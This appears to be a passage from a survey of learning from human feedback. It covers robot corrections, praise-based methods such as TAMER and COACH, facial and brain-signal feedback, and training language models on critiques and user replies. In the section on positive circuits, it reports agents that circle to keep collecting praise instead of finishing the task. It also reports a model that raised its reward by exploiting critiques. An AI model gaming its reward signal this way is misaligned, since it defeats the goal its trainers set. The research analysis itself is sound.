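A human correction is therefore labeled good regardless of what the value function predicts, while the robot's own actions get that label only if the value function rates them well enough. Adding this experience more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on folding varied laundry and making espresso, compared with the same model after reinforcement-learning pretraining and fine-tuning on demonstrations.

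None of the reported experiments removed only the corrections, so the results don't show how much the corrections contributed. Two tests used no interventions. In one, the robot folded T-shirts and shorts, and its completions per hour rose by 50% over two rounds. In the other, it had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position that often led to failure, and it reached a 97% success rate. For box assembly, each round combined 600 autonomous attempts with 360 that included interventions. Output doubled after two rounds, but either kind of data could have caused the increase.

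Amin and colleagues think corrections mainly fix large mistakes and help the robot find solutions it wouldn't discover alone. Taking over from the robot disrupts the run and doesn't improve subtler qualities such as speed, and even experts do it inconsistently.

### When the corrections are poor

Treating every correction as good is risky when the robot is hard to control. *ROVE* (2026) studies a humanoid with dexterous hands, which an operator controls through motion capture and a virtual-reality headset. When the operator takes over, her body doesn't quite match the robot's pose, and she can't feel what it is touching. Even skilled operators hesitate or pull the hand back before making any progress. The researchers call this the adaptation stage.

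The experiments covered two tasks, wiping a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster. HG-DAgger, which imitated all the interventions, did worse on both than the policy trained only on demonstrations. It learned the flaws in the operators' corrections, so its robot often hesitated as they had.

ROVE's value function estimates how well the robot could do from each situation, based on the better outcomes in the data. Suppose half of the interventions from a near-failure finish the task in 20 steps and the other half take 100. An ordinary value function predicts the average, 60 steps. ROVE gives more weight to outcomes that are better than predicted, and if it weights them nine times as heavily, the prediction becomes 28 steps. A recovery that takes 50 steps is then better than the ordinary prediction but worse than ROVE's. The policy learns to favour actions that score well, whether a person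 or the robot performed them. The value function also trains on videos of people doing the tasks by hand, which provide more examples of recovery.

Over three rounds of practice and intervention, the success rate rose from 45.0% to 80.0% on the whiteboard task and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster task. ROVE also had a higher average success rate than the researchers' version of RECAP. The tests were small, with 20 trials per policy on the whiteboard task and 30 on the toaster task.

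Timing also caused trouble for ROVE, which adds a penalty to mark the end of the failure. The researchers place this penalty after the adaptation stage. When they moved it to the start of the takeover and kept other settings fixed, whiteboard success fell from 65% to 50%. That is a difference of only three trials, but a plausible explanation is that the earlier penalty makes the operator's fumbling count as part of the recovery.

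Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, look for quality within each correction. A person plugging in a charger may always move one joint of the arm in the same way while another joint varies from one correction to the next. In their phone-charging data, the most variable joint had about three times the spread of the most consistent one. BEE trains a model to predict the human correction $h_i$ for each of the D parts of an action, along with its spread $\sigma_i$. The policy then looks for the most valuable action $a$ while keeping this measure below a fixed limit:

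$$\rho = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{(a_i - h_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

If the spread is 0.1 for one joint and 0.3 for another, moving the first joint 0.1 away from its predicted correction adds nine times as much to the sum as moving the second joint the same distance. The robot therefore stays close to the person's corrections where they are consistent and has more freedom elsewhere.

Zhao and colleagues compared BEE with two other methods that build on an existing vision-language-action model. DSRL improves the model through practice but can't use human corrections. RLT can use them, but during an intervention it replaces the robot's proposed action in the data with the human's. The table gives success rates after equal amounts of robot experience.

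| Task | Original policy | DSRL | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100.0% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0.0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
| Aligning a cloth | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% |

Corrections can make a good policy worse. On phone charging, RLT fell well below the policy it started from, though it reached 96.7% with about three times as much experience. Plain DAgger fell from 90% to 63.3% on the same task. HIL-SERL, which learns a new policy for each task, scored zero on both tasks Zhao and colleagues tried it on. Each task took around a minute and training was limited to tens of attempts, so these scores don't contradict HIL-SERL's earlier results.

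BEE's ablations show that results depend heavily on how a system uses corrections. Training the policy directly on raw corrections gave much worse results on the snack task. Applying the same tightness to every joint worked as well as BEE on phone charging but much worse on the snack task. BEE differs from DSRL in several ways, and none of the ablations removed the corrections, so we can't tell how much of BEE's lead over DSRL comes from them. The scores for phone charging and cloth alignment cover only the most delicate part of each task, since the original policy handled the approach.

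Another option is to make corrections easier to give and then discard the bad ones. In Zou, Shi and colleagues' *RoboPrompt* (2026), a person draws a line on the camera image, marks a point or gives a rough direction, and the robot's policy generates the detailed movement. Before retraining, the system keeps only successful runs that resemble expert demonstrations and don't take too long. For one vision-language-action model, two or three rounds of this raised average success across three tasks by 15.5% and reduced interventions from 2.86 to 1.60 per run.

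### Marking errors after the event

A person can also show a robot where it went wrong without touching it, or even being there at the time. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind studied this with simulated characters in a 3D playhouse in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). In each five-minute episode, a person gave instructions, such as "Take the tissue roll and put it on the bathtub", or asked questions, and an agent tried to respond. The agent had first learned by imitating people in the same role.

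Ordinary preference labels require raters to compare episodes, which was hard in the researchers' experience because the rooms, conversations and tasks could differ. Even if two long episodes started identically, they would soon diverge. So the researchers asked raters to watch one recording at a time and mark moments when the agent made progress or a mistake. For example, a rater would give a positive mark when the agent picked up the tissue roll and a negative mark when it dropped the roll. The researchers collected 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, about 14 per episode.

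The researchers turned these marks into comparisons between moments in the same episode. When a rater put a positive mark between an earlier moment t and a later moment t′, the later one counts as preferred, and a negative mark means the reverse. Their inter-temporal Bradley–Terry model gives each moment a score U based on everything up to that point, then applies the usual Bradley–Terry formula to the two scores.

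Training left out any pair of moments with both positive and negative marks between them. It included deliberately wrong examples, made by replacing an episode's instruction or the agent's words with those from another episode.

The agent's reward at each step was the change in score, $U_{t+1} - U_t$. If picking up the roll raises the score from 1 to 3, the agent earns 2 points, and it loses them if dropping the roll returns the score to 1. The rewards over an episode add up to the final score minus the starting score. A standard preference label on the whole episode would not have identified either event.

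The agent practiced in recreations of recorded episodes, acting freely while the system replayed the person's instructions. The recorded person couldn't react, so the agent couldn't learn to ask a clarifying question and use the answer. The trained agent still succeeded in 89% of new live interactions, about 93% of the human success rate, and did significantly better than the agent trained only by imitation.

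The researchers also repeated the cycle of collecting marks and retraining for one task, building towers. They used 55,000 episodes in the first round and another 66,000 in the second. The agent improved after each round, and after the second it scored higher than people on that task's test.

Marks on the agent's own behaviour were on-policy, but raters made them afterwards from video, so the study shows that people can usefully locate errors without interacting live with the learner. Some recorded episodes did include live corrections, in which a second person took over when the agent was failing. Abramson and colleagues didn't train another agent on comparisons of whole episodes, so the results don't show how much the marks improved on ordinary preference labels.

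When raters mark moments, they tend to notice immediate progress and mistakes, and the model gives every mark equal importance. An agent may therefore avoid a step that looks like a setback even when the task requires it, such as taking apart a tower to rebuild it properly. The gains were larger for movement than for answering questions.

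## What can a learner gain from praise, facial expressions and teaching?

A person can also praise or criticise a robot while it works. Her facial expressions may give it feedback too, even if she doesn't mean to teach it. These signals take little effort to give, but they don't show what the robot should have done instead, and the robot has to work out which behaviour prompted each one. A person who is deliberately teaching can help by choosing what to demonstrate.

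### Praise as a label on recent actions

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, a method for learning from a trainer who presses one key for praise and another for criticism. It assumes that she has already considered where an action is likely to lead, so the learner doesn't have to work out the long-term consequences itself. TAMER fits a model Ĥ that predicts how much she would approve of each action a in a situation s, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction:

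$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat{H}(s, a')$$

The agent gets no other reward. It also learns nothing from silence, because the trainer may have looked away or finished.

People need at least 0.2 seconds to respond, and by then a fast agent has moved on. TAMER therefore divides each signal among the preceding steps according to how likely each one is to have prompted it. If f is the probability density of the trainer's delay, a step that began $t_i$ seconds before the signal and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it gets the share

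$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

Knox and Stone tested this on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed that the trainer's delay was equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If the trainer presses a key just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

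Nine people also used feedback such as praise to train agents to play Tetris. By the third game, their agents cleared about 66 lines on average, while the self-taught programs in the main comparison had cleared five at most. But the best of those programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent any further.

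*Deep TAMER* (2017) extended TAMER to deep neural networks. Two standard reinforcement learning methods learned nothing useful in the 15 minutes that Deep TAMER's human trainers had. The paper argues that people could train agents to outperform their trainers, because some tasks are easier to judge than to do.

### Why praise makes a poor reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, usually counting later ones slightly less. This can work badly when the rewards are praise, because people give so much of it. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) studied 46 people who had trained agents on Tetris or Mountain Car. Of these, 45 gave more praise than criticism, including eight whose Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines a game, and one gave equal amounts.

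Suppose a person gives the coffee robot half a point for each of the 20 steps around the laptop and 10 points for arriving, and the robot values each point 1% less for every step it has to wait. The delivery is then worth about 17 points. Circling the laptop forever is worth

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.99^t \times 0.5 = 50$$

Arriving ends the run, so the praise stops. She would have to give 50 points for arriving, a hundred times her usual praise, to make delivery worth as much as circling.

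Knox and Stone call these loops positive circuits. They modelled the praise given by 19 Mountain Car trainers and used ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the total, without discounting later praise. All 19 agents performed as badly as possible. In a separate experiment with a simple maze, 86.6% of trainers created at least one loop that earned more praise than criticism. At each discount rate, the agents that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of praise to criticism than those that did.

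TAMER avoids the loops by considering only the praise for the next action. The trainer then has to micromanage the agent, which learns what to do at each point but not what the goal is. Knox and Stone solved the problem in the maze another way, by sending the agent back to the start when it reached the goal and letting it continue earning praise. Reaching the goal no longer cut off future rewards, and agents that looked far ahead learned the task well. They also seemed to learn more about where the goal was, which would help if someone blocked the usual route. But the problem returned when the agent mainly updated its estimates for places near its current position, as many algorithms do in larger tasks.

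### People praise improvement

TAMER also assumes that the same action deserves the same praise throughout training. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this by asking people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two rounds it was bad, alright or good, depending on the group. In the third round it was alright for every group, with the dog taking a safe but slow route.

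On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the first step of the third round an average of 9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. So people praised or criticized the same step depending on what came before it. This supports the earlier suggestion that people judge a robot relative to what they expect of it.

MacGlashan and colleagues compare such feedback to the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour. If Q is the total reward to expect after taking action a and then following policy π, and V is the total to expect from following π throughout, then

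$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Their method, COACH, uses the person's feedback f in place of a calculated advantage. If θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers and α for the learning speed, the update is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The last factor is the direction that makes the action more likely. Praise moves the policy in that direction and criticism moves it the opposite way.

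Suppose the detour around the laptop is worth 10 points, the path over it is worth 0, and the robot takes the detour 20% of the time. The robot averages 2 points, so the detour earns 10 − 2 = 8 points of praise. If θ is the log-odds of the detour, the last factor is one minus the detour's probability, or 0.8. With α = 0.2, the update adds 0.2 × 8 × 0.8 = 1.28 to θ, which raises the chance of a detour to 47%. The robot now averages 4.7 points, so its next detour earns only 5.3 points of praise, and the update raises the chance to 61%.

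| | Chance of detour | Usual result | Feedback for the detour | Feedback for a mediocre path worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 2.0 | +8.0 | +3.0 |
| After one update | 47% | 4.7 | +5.3 | +0.3 |
| After two updates | 61% | 6.1 | +3.9 | −1.1 |

The last column assumes that the robot almost never takes the mediocre path. A person would praise that path early in training and criticise it later, as people did with the dog.

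When a trainer's praise fades, TAMER can wrongly treat this as a change of mind. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball and drive forward when it saw a cylinder. They taught it to stay still with many quick presses of the praise button. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they praised it with a single press, it drove forward. The single press was weaker than the earlier praise, so TAMER lowered the predicted approval for staying still to less than that for driving forward. In COACH, by contrast, any praise for an action strengthens it.

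With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER failed on the two that combined simpler skills. This was a small test, since one of the researchers trained the robot and the team had designed its visual features by hand.

The advantage also only approximates how people give feedback. A dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of zero, but people who had already seen the alright dog take the slow route marked it down by 18 points. They had been told to get it to the goal as fast as possible, so they were probably also comparing it with a fixed standard. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges if feedback equals the advantage exactly, but people have to guess the robot's policy from what they see it do.

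The delay that allows for human reaction time also needs adjusting. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), a delay of just over a second worked, while the original COACH tests used 0.2 seconds.

### Learning from faces

Facial expressions could provide feedback without key presses. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) combined them with TAMER, but its participants knew they were teaching. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) wanted to use reactions that people didn't intend as teaching. They had 17 people watch a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. To give the participants a reason to care, the researchers based their pay on the taxi's score. The participants knew their reactions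 were being recorded, but they didn't know why.

Six of the researchers first watched the recordings with the objects disguised and tried to rank the three kinds of object by value from the facial expressions. On average they put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 41% to 78%. The expressions do carry information about value, but it is hard to read, even for people who know what they are looking for.

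A neural network then learned to predict rewards from the facial movements and head motion in the recordings. On episodes held back from training, it ranked the objects better than chance (p = 0.002). In a live test with ten new people, the taxi updated its estimate of the rewards from their facial reactions as they watched. It did better than a random policy with nine of them, and with seven it ended up favouring a reward function that would lead to the best behaviour. A random policy is easy to beat, though, and each person watched only one episode.

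The network also transferred to a task in which a robot arm sorted rubbish. When Cui and colleagues combined the reactions of 14 people, its ranking of eight recorded attempts had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same people had also provided training data for the taxi task, so this is evidence of transfer to a new task but not to new people.

### Gaze and brain signals

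*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) added eye-tracking features, such as how long a reader looks at each word, to a reward model for language models. On one preference dataset, the accuracy of a model based on Llama 3 rose from 65.5% to as much as 71.5%, and on another from 53.3% to 62.4%. Guessing would give 50% on either dataset.

But the gaze features were predicted from the text by another model, not measured from readers, so they contained no new information about what a particular rater noticed or thought. They may still have helped by drawing the reward model's attention to the words that readers usually dwell on. The researchers didn't use the improved reward model to train a chatbot, so it isn't known whether a chatbot's answers would improve too.

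When human observers notice an error, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response that scalp electrodes can detect. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), earlier systems often reduced this response to a yes-or-no signal, and many needed calibration for each user.

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) instead bases part of a robot arm's reward on the estimated probability that the observer saw an error. Without brain signals, the arm succeeded 22% of the time. The table shows how the result depended on the weight given to the signals.

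| Weight on brain signals | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 22% | 33% | 30% | 37% | 26% | 14% |

Results varied widely within each setting, with standard deviations of 32 to 45 percentage points, so the improvement is only suggestive. False alarms may explain why a high weight did harm. If 5% of the arm's actions were errors and the decoder were right 80% of the time, it would correctly flag 4% of all actions and wrongly flag 19%, so only about one alarm in six would be real.

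*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) explores another technique, which uses near-infrared light to track blood oxygen in the brain. The paper notes that electrical signals are brief and easily disturbed.

### Choosing examples in order to teach

A person who wants a robot to learn a task may demonstrate it differently than she would if she only wanted to finish it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models their interaction as a game in which both want to maximise the person's reward but only she knows what it is, so she has a reason to teach the robot and it has a reason to learn from her.

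In their example, she makes office supplies and then the robot makes more. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ. The robot knows only that θ is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. She can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1.00. If she makes two staples, a robot that assumes she is making what she likes best will infer that θ is below 0.5. It will act on the average of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, it will infer that she values them equally and make 50 of each, worth 50 to her. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own items but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

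Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that she should make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. They also simulated navigation tasks with 500 reward functions. In these tasks, a teacher might visit two rewarding places to show that both matter, while an expert would go straight to the better one and stay there. The robot lost less reward after the teaching demonstrations than after the expert ones, even though its algorithm assumed the demonstrator was an expert.

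A robot can learn more from a person's actions if it correctly assumes that she is teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates this with a robot that is learning whether it may cross some grass. If the grass is allowed, someone who is just walking takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% estimate that grass is allowed, then sees her take the pavement. If it assumes she is just walking, it will lower that estimate to one in three. If it assumes she is teaching, it will rule grass out. This second inference is better if she is teaching, but overconfident if she isn't.

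Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solved larger versions of the game. The simulated person taught the robot through her actions, and the robot earned more reward for her by interpreting them as teaching.

### Do people teach this way?

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) reports experiments which suggest that people act differently when they are teaching, at least when the learner is another person. In one, 60 participants crossed a grid where each of three tile colours was either safe or lost them points. Half just played, while the rest were told that another person would watch and learn from them. The teachers crossed more of the safe colours and sometimes looped back. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the players, but earned just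 as many points.

A standard learning algorithm inferred the tile values more accurately from the teachers, even though it assumed that they were only playing. The teachers' extra steps were on safe tiles and fitted the true rewards, unlike the exaggerated detour described earlier, which would mislead the algorithm.

Milli and Dragan used the same data to ask what a robot should assume when it doesn't know whether someone is teaching. They also prove a general ranking. In the formula, U is the payoff that the person and robot share, the first entry is what she does, and the second is what the robot assumes she is doing:

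$$U(\text{teach},\text{teach}) \ge U(\text{teach},\text{do}) \ge U(\text{do},\text{do}) \ge U(\text{do},\text{teach})$$

The outer inequalities hold because the robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it assumes. The middle one holds because teaching, by definition, works at least as well as plain doing when the robot expects plain doing. So wrongly assuming that someone is teaching is never better than failing to recognize that she is, and it can be worse.

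The human data confirmed this. Surprisingly, even when people were trying to teach, the robot built to expect teaching did slightly worse than the one that wasn't, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Milli and Dragan think this is because people vary in how much they teach, but estimating how much each person taught didn't help. They suggest building robots that are easier to teach instead of ones that rely on a detailed theory of their teachers. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) likewise warns that ideal teaching may be harder for people than doing the task well, because they also have to think about how the robot learns.

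### How far does the comparison with children go?

Children learn partly from how people respond to them, and people may expect machines to do the same. Ho and colleagues cite experiments in which children imitated more, and learned more abstract ideas about what things are for, when an adult signalled that she was teaching.

Machines have learned from praise, including praise that fades as they improve, but in the original tests of TAMER and COACH, engineers chose the features the machines learned from. The evidence for learning from unintended reactions is weaker. Recognising that someone is teaching has helped simulated robots paired with simulated teachers, but it gave no advantage in Milli and Dragan's test with demonstrations from real people.

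The comparison is still only an analogy in other respects. A toddler may look at a parent's face before touching something unfamiliar, whereas EMPATHIC's taxi never chose when to check someone's reaction. Its network also learned to read faces from recordings labelled with the true rewards, which no child gets. These agents pursue approval because engineers made it their objective, so their success doesn't show that a machine would come to care about people's reactions as a child does.

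### Ambiguous reactions and consent

A smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and in ordinary use a person may be reacting to something unrelated to the learner, such as a message on their phone. Cui and colleagues add that people may react late or in anticipation, that some expressions last less than half a second, and that the meaning of an expression varies with the person and the context. They also cite research on cultural differences in how people recognise expressions. Their network learned from 17 people, so it could misread groups who were missing from its training data. Training it on each user might help, but that would require more recordings of each user's face.

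Consent is difficult because these methods depend on reactions that people don't control. Cui and colleagues got people's consent to record them, but explained the purpose only at the end so that they wouldn't perform for the camera. A company that explained the purpose in advance would treat its users more fairly, but might get less natural reactions. Some people might fake reactions to steer the robot, which could be dangerous in a hospital corridor. Cui and colleagues also warn that others could use the same technique without consent, for example to make political messages more persuasive.

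The problem is greater with brain signals. People can decide not to press a praise key and can try to keep a straight face, but the brain's response to an error is involuntary, so someone wearing electrodes can't choose which reactions to share.

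## How can a model be trained on what people say about its answers?

People who are unhappy with a chatbot's answer often tell it what was wrong. If someone asks for a summary of a proposal and then writes "you left out the costs", that comment is more informative than a thumbs-down. But the usual training methods can't use it directly, because reinforcement learning needs a score and imitation learning needs a good answer to copy.

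Training also has to improve the model's first answer, before anyone has commented on it. A chatbot that has just read "you left out the costs" can usually write a better summary, because the comment is now part of the text it is responding to. But the next user will expect the first summary to include the costs.

### Imitating the revision

Early projects fine-tuned models on revised answers. *RL4F* (2023) describes a 2022 project in which people wrote critiques and improved versions of a model's outputs, and researchers fine-tuned the model on the improved versions. The summariser that learned from 100 written comments was trained in a similar way, except that the model wrote the revisions itself. In *Self-Refine* (2023), a model criticises and rewrites its own answer without any training. This can improve one conversation, but the model's parameters don't change, so it doesn't do any better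 in the next one.

Imitation trains the model only on revisions that turned out well. It also gives a success on an easy question as much weight as a success on one the model almost always gets wrong.

### Training on second attempts

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, turned this approach into reinforcement learning:

1. The model answers a question.
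2. A judge writes a critique of the answer.
3. The model sees the question, its answer and the critique, and tries again.
4. Training changes how likely the model is to give the second answer when it sees only the question.

The size and direction of the change in step 4 depend on how the second answer's reward compares with a baseline. If R is the reward and b the baseline, the weight on answer i is

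$$A_i = R_i - b$$

Training makes an answer more likely if its weight is positive and less likely if its weight is negative. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for language models, samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. The obvious baseline here, the average reward of the second attempts, can leave the model with nothing to learn from.

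Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, then gets it right all eight times after the critiques. If the baseline is the average second-attempt reward, which is 1, every revised answer gets a weight of 1 − 1 = 0, and the model learns nothing from eight good answers to a question it usually gets wrong. Using the average first-attempt reward of 0.25 as the baseline instead gives each revised answer a weight of 0.75. Correct revisions then get zero weight only if all the first attempts were right too.

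The problem grows as the critiques improve. If each second attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N get the same result is $p^N + (1-p)^N$. With eight attempts and a 95% success rate, a second-attempt baseline would leave no signal on 66% of questions. In Song and colleagues' tests, the first-attempt baseline worked considerably better, and imitating only the correct revisions did worse than using either baseline.

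The second answers also aren't a fair sample of what the model would write without a critique. The standard correction multiplies each answer's weight by the ratio of its probability without the critique to its probability with it. This ratio becomes very unstable over a long answer. In a 500-word answer, a 1% difference per word shrinks the weight to 0.7% of its original size if every word is less likely without the critique, or increases it 145-fold if every word is more likely. Song and colleagues got better results by leaving the correction out and accepting some bias.

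### Predicting the critique

Their other method trains the model to predict what the judge will say. Given a question x and the model's answer y, the model is penalised by the negative log-probability it assigned to the actual critique c:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \pi(c \mid x, y)$$

Training a model to predict critiques of its answers can help even though it doesn't show the model a better answer, partly because rewards are scarce early in training. On one puzzle, the untrained model succeeded only about once in a thousand attempts, but every failure comes with a critique it can learn from. Predicting that critique requires some internal representation of the mistake, and the model uses the same parameters to write its answers. Song and colleagues support this with a mathematical analysis, though it assumes a simplified model and a fixed set of attempts. A model trained this way can also criticise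 and revise its own answers in use, but its gains levelled off after a few rounds.

Both methods supplement ordinary reinforcement learning. The table shows the model's scores on its first attempt after training, with no critique. Puzzle and maths scores are percentages, and writing scores are out of ten.

| Task | Before training | Rewards only | Rewards for both attempts, critique shown | Training on second attempts | Predicting critiques |
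|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-tellers and liars puzzle | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary matrix puzzle | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest-path puzzle | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| WritingBench (varied writing) | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.4 |

The middle column shows results when the model simply sees critiques during training and is rewarded for both attempts. On most tasks its first attempts were hardly better than with rewards alone, because it could increase its reward by getting better at using critiques. The binary matrix puzzle was a big exception. The gains from the two new methods were largest on puzzles and smaller on maths, where the test problems came from a different source than the training problems.

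The content of the critiques mattered. Training on second attempts did worse when the researchers replaced the critiques with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. But all the critiques came from a language model rather than from people. This judge had 235 billion parameters and the learner had eight billion, so some of the improvement may come from the judge's greater knowledge.

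### Finding the words that went wrong

A model can also learn from feedback without writing a second answer. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a program and receives the result of running it, such as a "division by zero" error with a line number. The model then recalculates how likely it would have been to write each word of the original program given that result. Training moves the model's original probabilities towards the recalculated ones. This is called self-distillation because the teacher is the same model after it has received the feedback.

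On 131 recent programming-contest problems, this raised the accuracy of the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B from 27.9% to 48.8%. GRPO, which trains a model only on whether its programs pass their tests, reached 41.2%. Training the model to imitate the teacher's successful answers reached 42.7% and needed twice as many generated answers.

Some of the gain came from the feedback itself and some from applying it word by word. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the word-level signals into one number per program, the method still beat GRPO, but by less. Besides error messages, the teacher saw a successful program if another attempt at the same problem had produced one. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with execution results alone, 42.6% with successful programs alone and 48.3% with both.

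### Learning from the user's next message

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, apply the same method to conversations, with the user's next message in place of the execution result. The learning signal for each word is

$$A_i = \ln \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here x is the conversation so far, o is the user's next message, $y_i$ is a word of the model's answer (strictly, a token, which may be part of a word or a punctuation mark), and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before it. A positive value means that the word looks better when the model is given the user's message, so training makes the word more likely. A negative value means that it looks worse, so training makes it less likely.

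In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user replies "I said YES or NO only". The probabilities below are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Token | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.35 | −0.69 |
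| is | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| wet | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |

The comma is penalized most because the model should have stopped there. Making the comma less likely makes its alternatives more likely, including ending the answer. A thumbs-down on the whole answer would have penalized "YES" as much as the comma. If the user had changed the subject, the two columns of probabilities would have been nearly the same, and the model would have learned almost nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues saw this when they followed a request for an email with an unrelated arithmetic problem.

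They also offer a theoretical interpretation in which, under idealised assumptions, training maximises the user's hidden reward, up to a normalising term. One assumption is that the model treats the next message as Bayesian evidence about the answer before it. This fits complaints badly, because a message like "I said YES or NO only" usually follows an answer that broke the rule. Strict Bayesian updating on that message would make the model consider such an answer more likely, but the method needs the opposite. In practice, the prompt tells the model to use the message as guidance, and the method depends on the model doing so.

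The main test used 14,000 real conversations from a public collection, which provided about 50,000 user replies. An earlier project had selected these conversations because they contained signs of feedback, such as complaints or requests for changes, keeping about 3% of the collection. The logged answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, not the model being trained, so the training wasn't on-policy.

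| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Following precise instructions | Hard maths and coding prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |

AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often an automatic judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, after adjusting for length. The smaller model gained more on this test but got worse on hard prompts. Two versions of Olmo 3, another open model, improved by about one point on AlpacaEval.

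Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the gains didn't come from copying them. Selecting conversations with feedback helped. When trained on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B reached only 50.7 on AlpacaEval and fell to 13.4 on hard prompts.

The same method can adapt a model to one person. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons, rising to over 95% after 200 exchanges. The model soon adapted when the user's tastes reversed. But a single language model both simulated the user and judged the answers, using a written description of the user's tastes, so real users may be harder to learn from.

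### Splitting a reply into a score and a hint

A reply such as "thanks, looks good" is purely evaluative, while "you should have checked the file first" also tells the model what to do differently. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, separate these two kinds of information. Their system trains personal agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks on a user's computer, while people use them. After each action, a judge model reads the user's reply or the result of the action and produces up to two signals:

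- An evaluative score of +1, −1 or 0. A repeated request counts as a sign of dissatisfaction, for example.
- A directive hint, if the reply contains a useful correction. The judge rewrites the correction as a short instruction, and the system compares the model's word probabilities with and without it, as in self-distillation.

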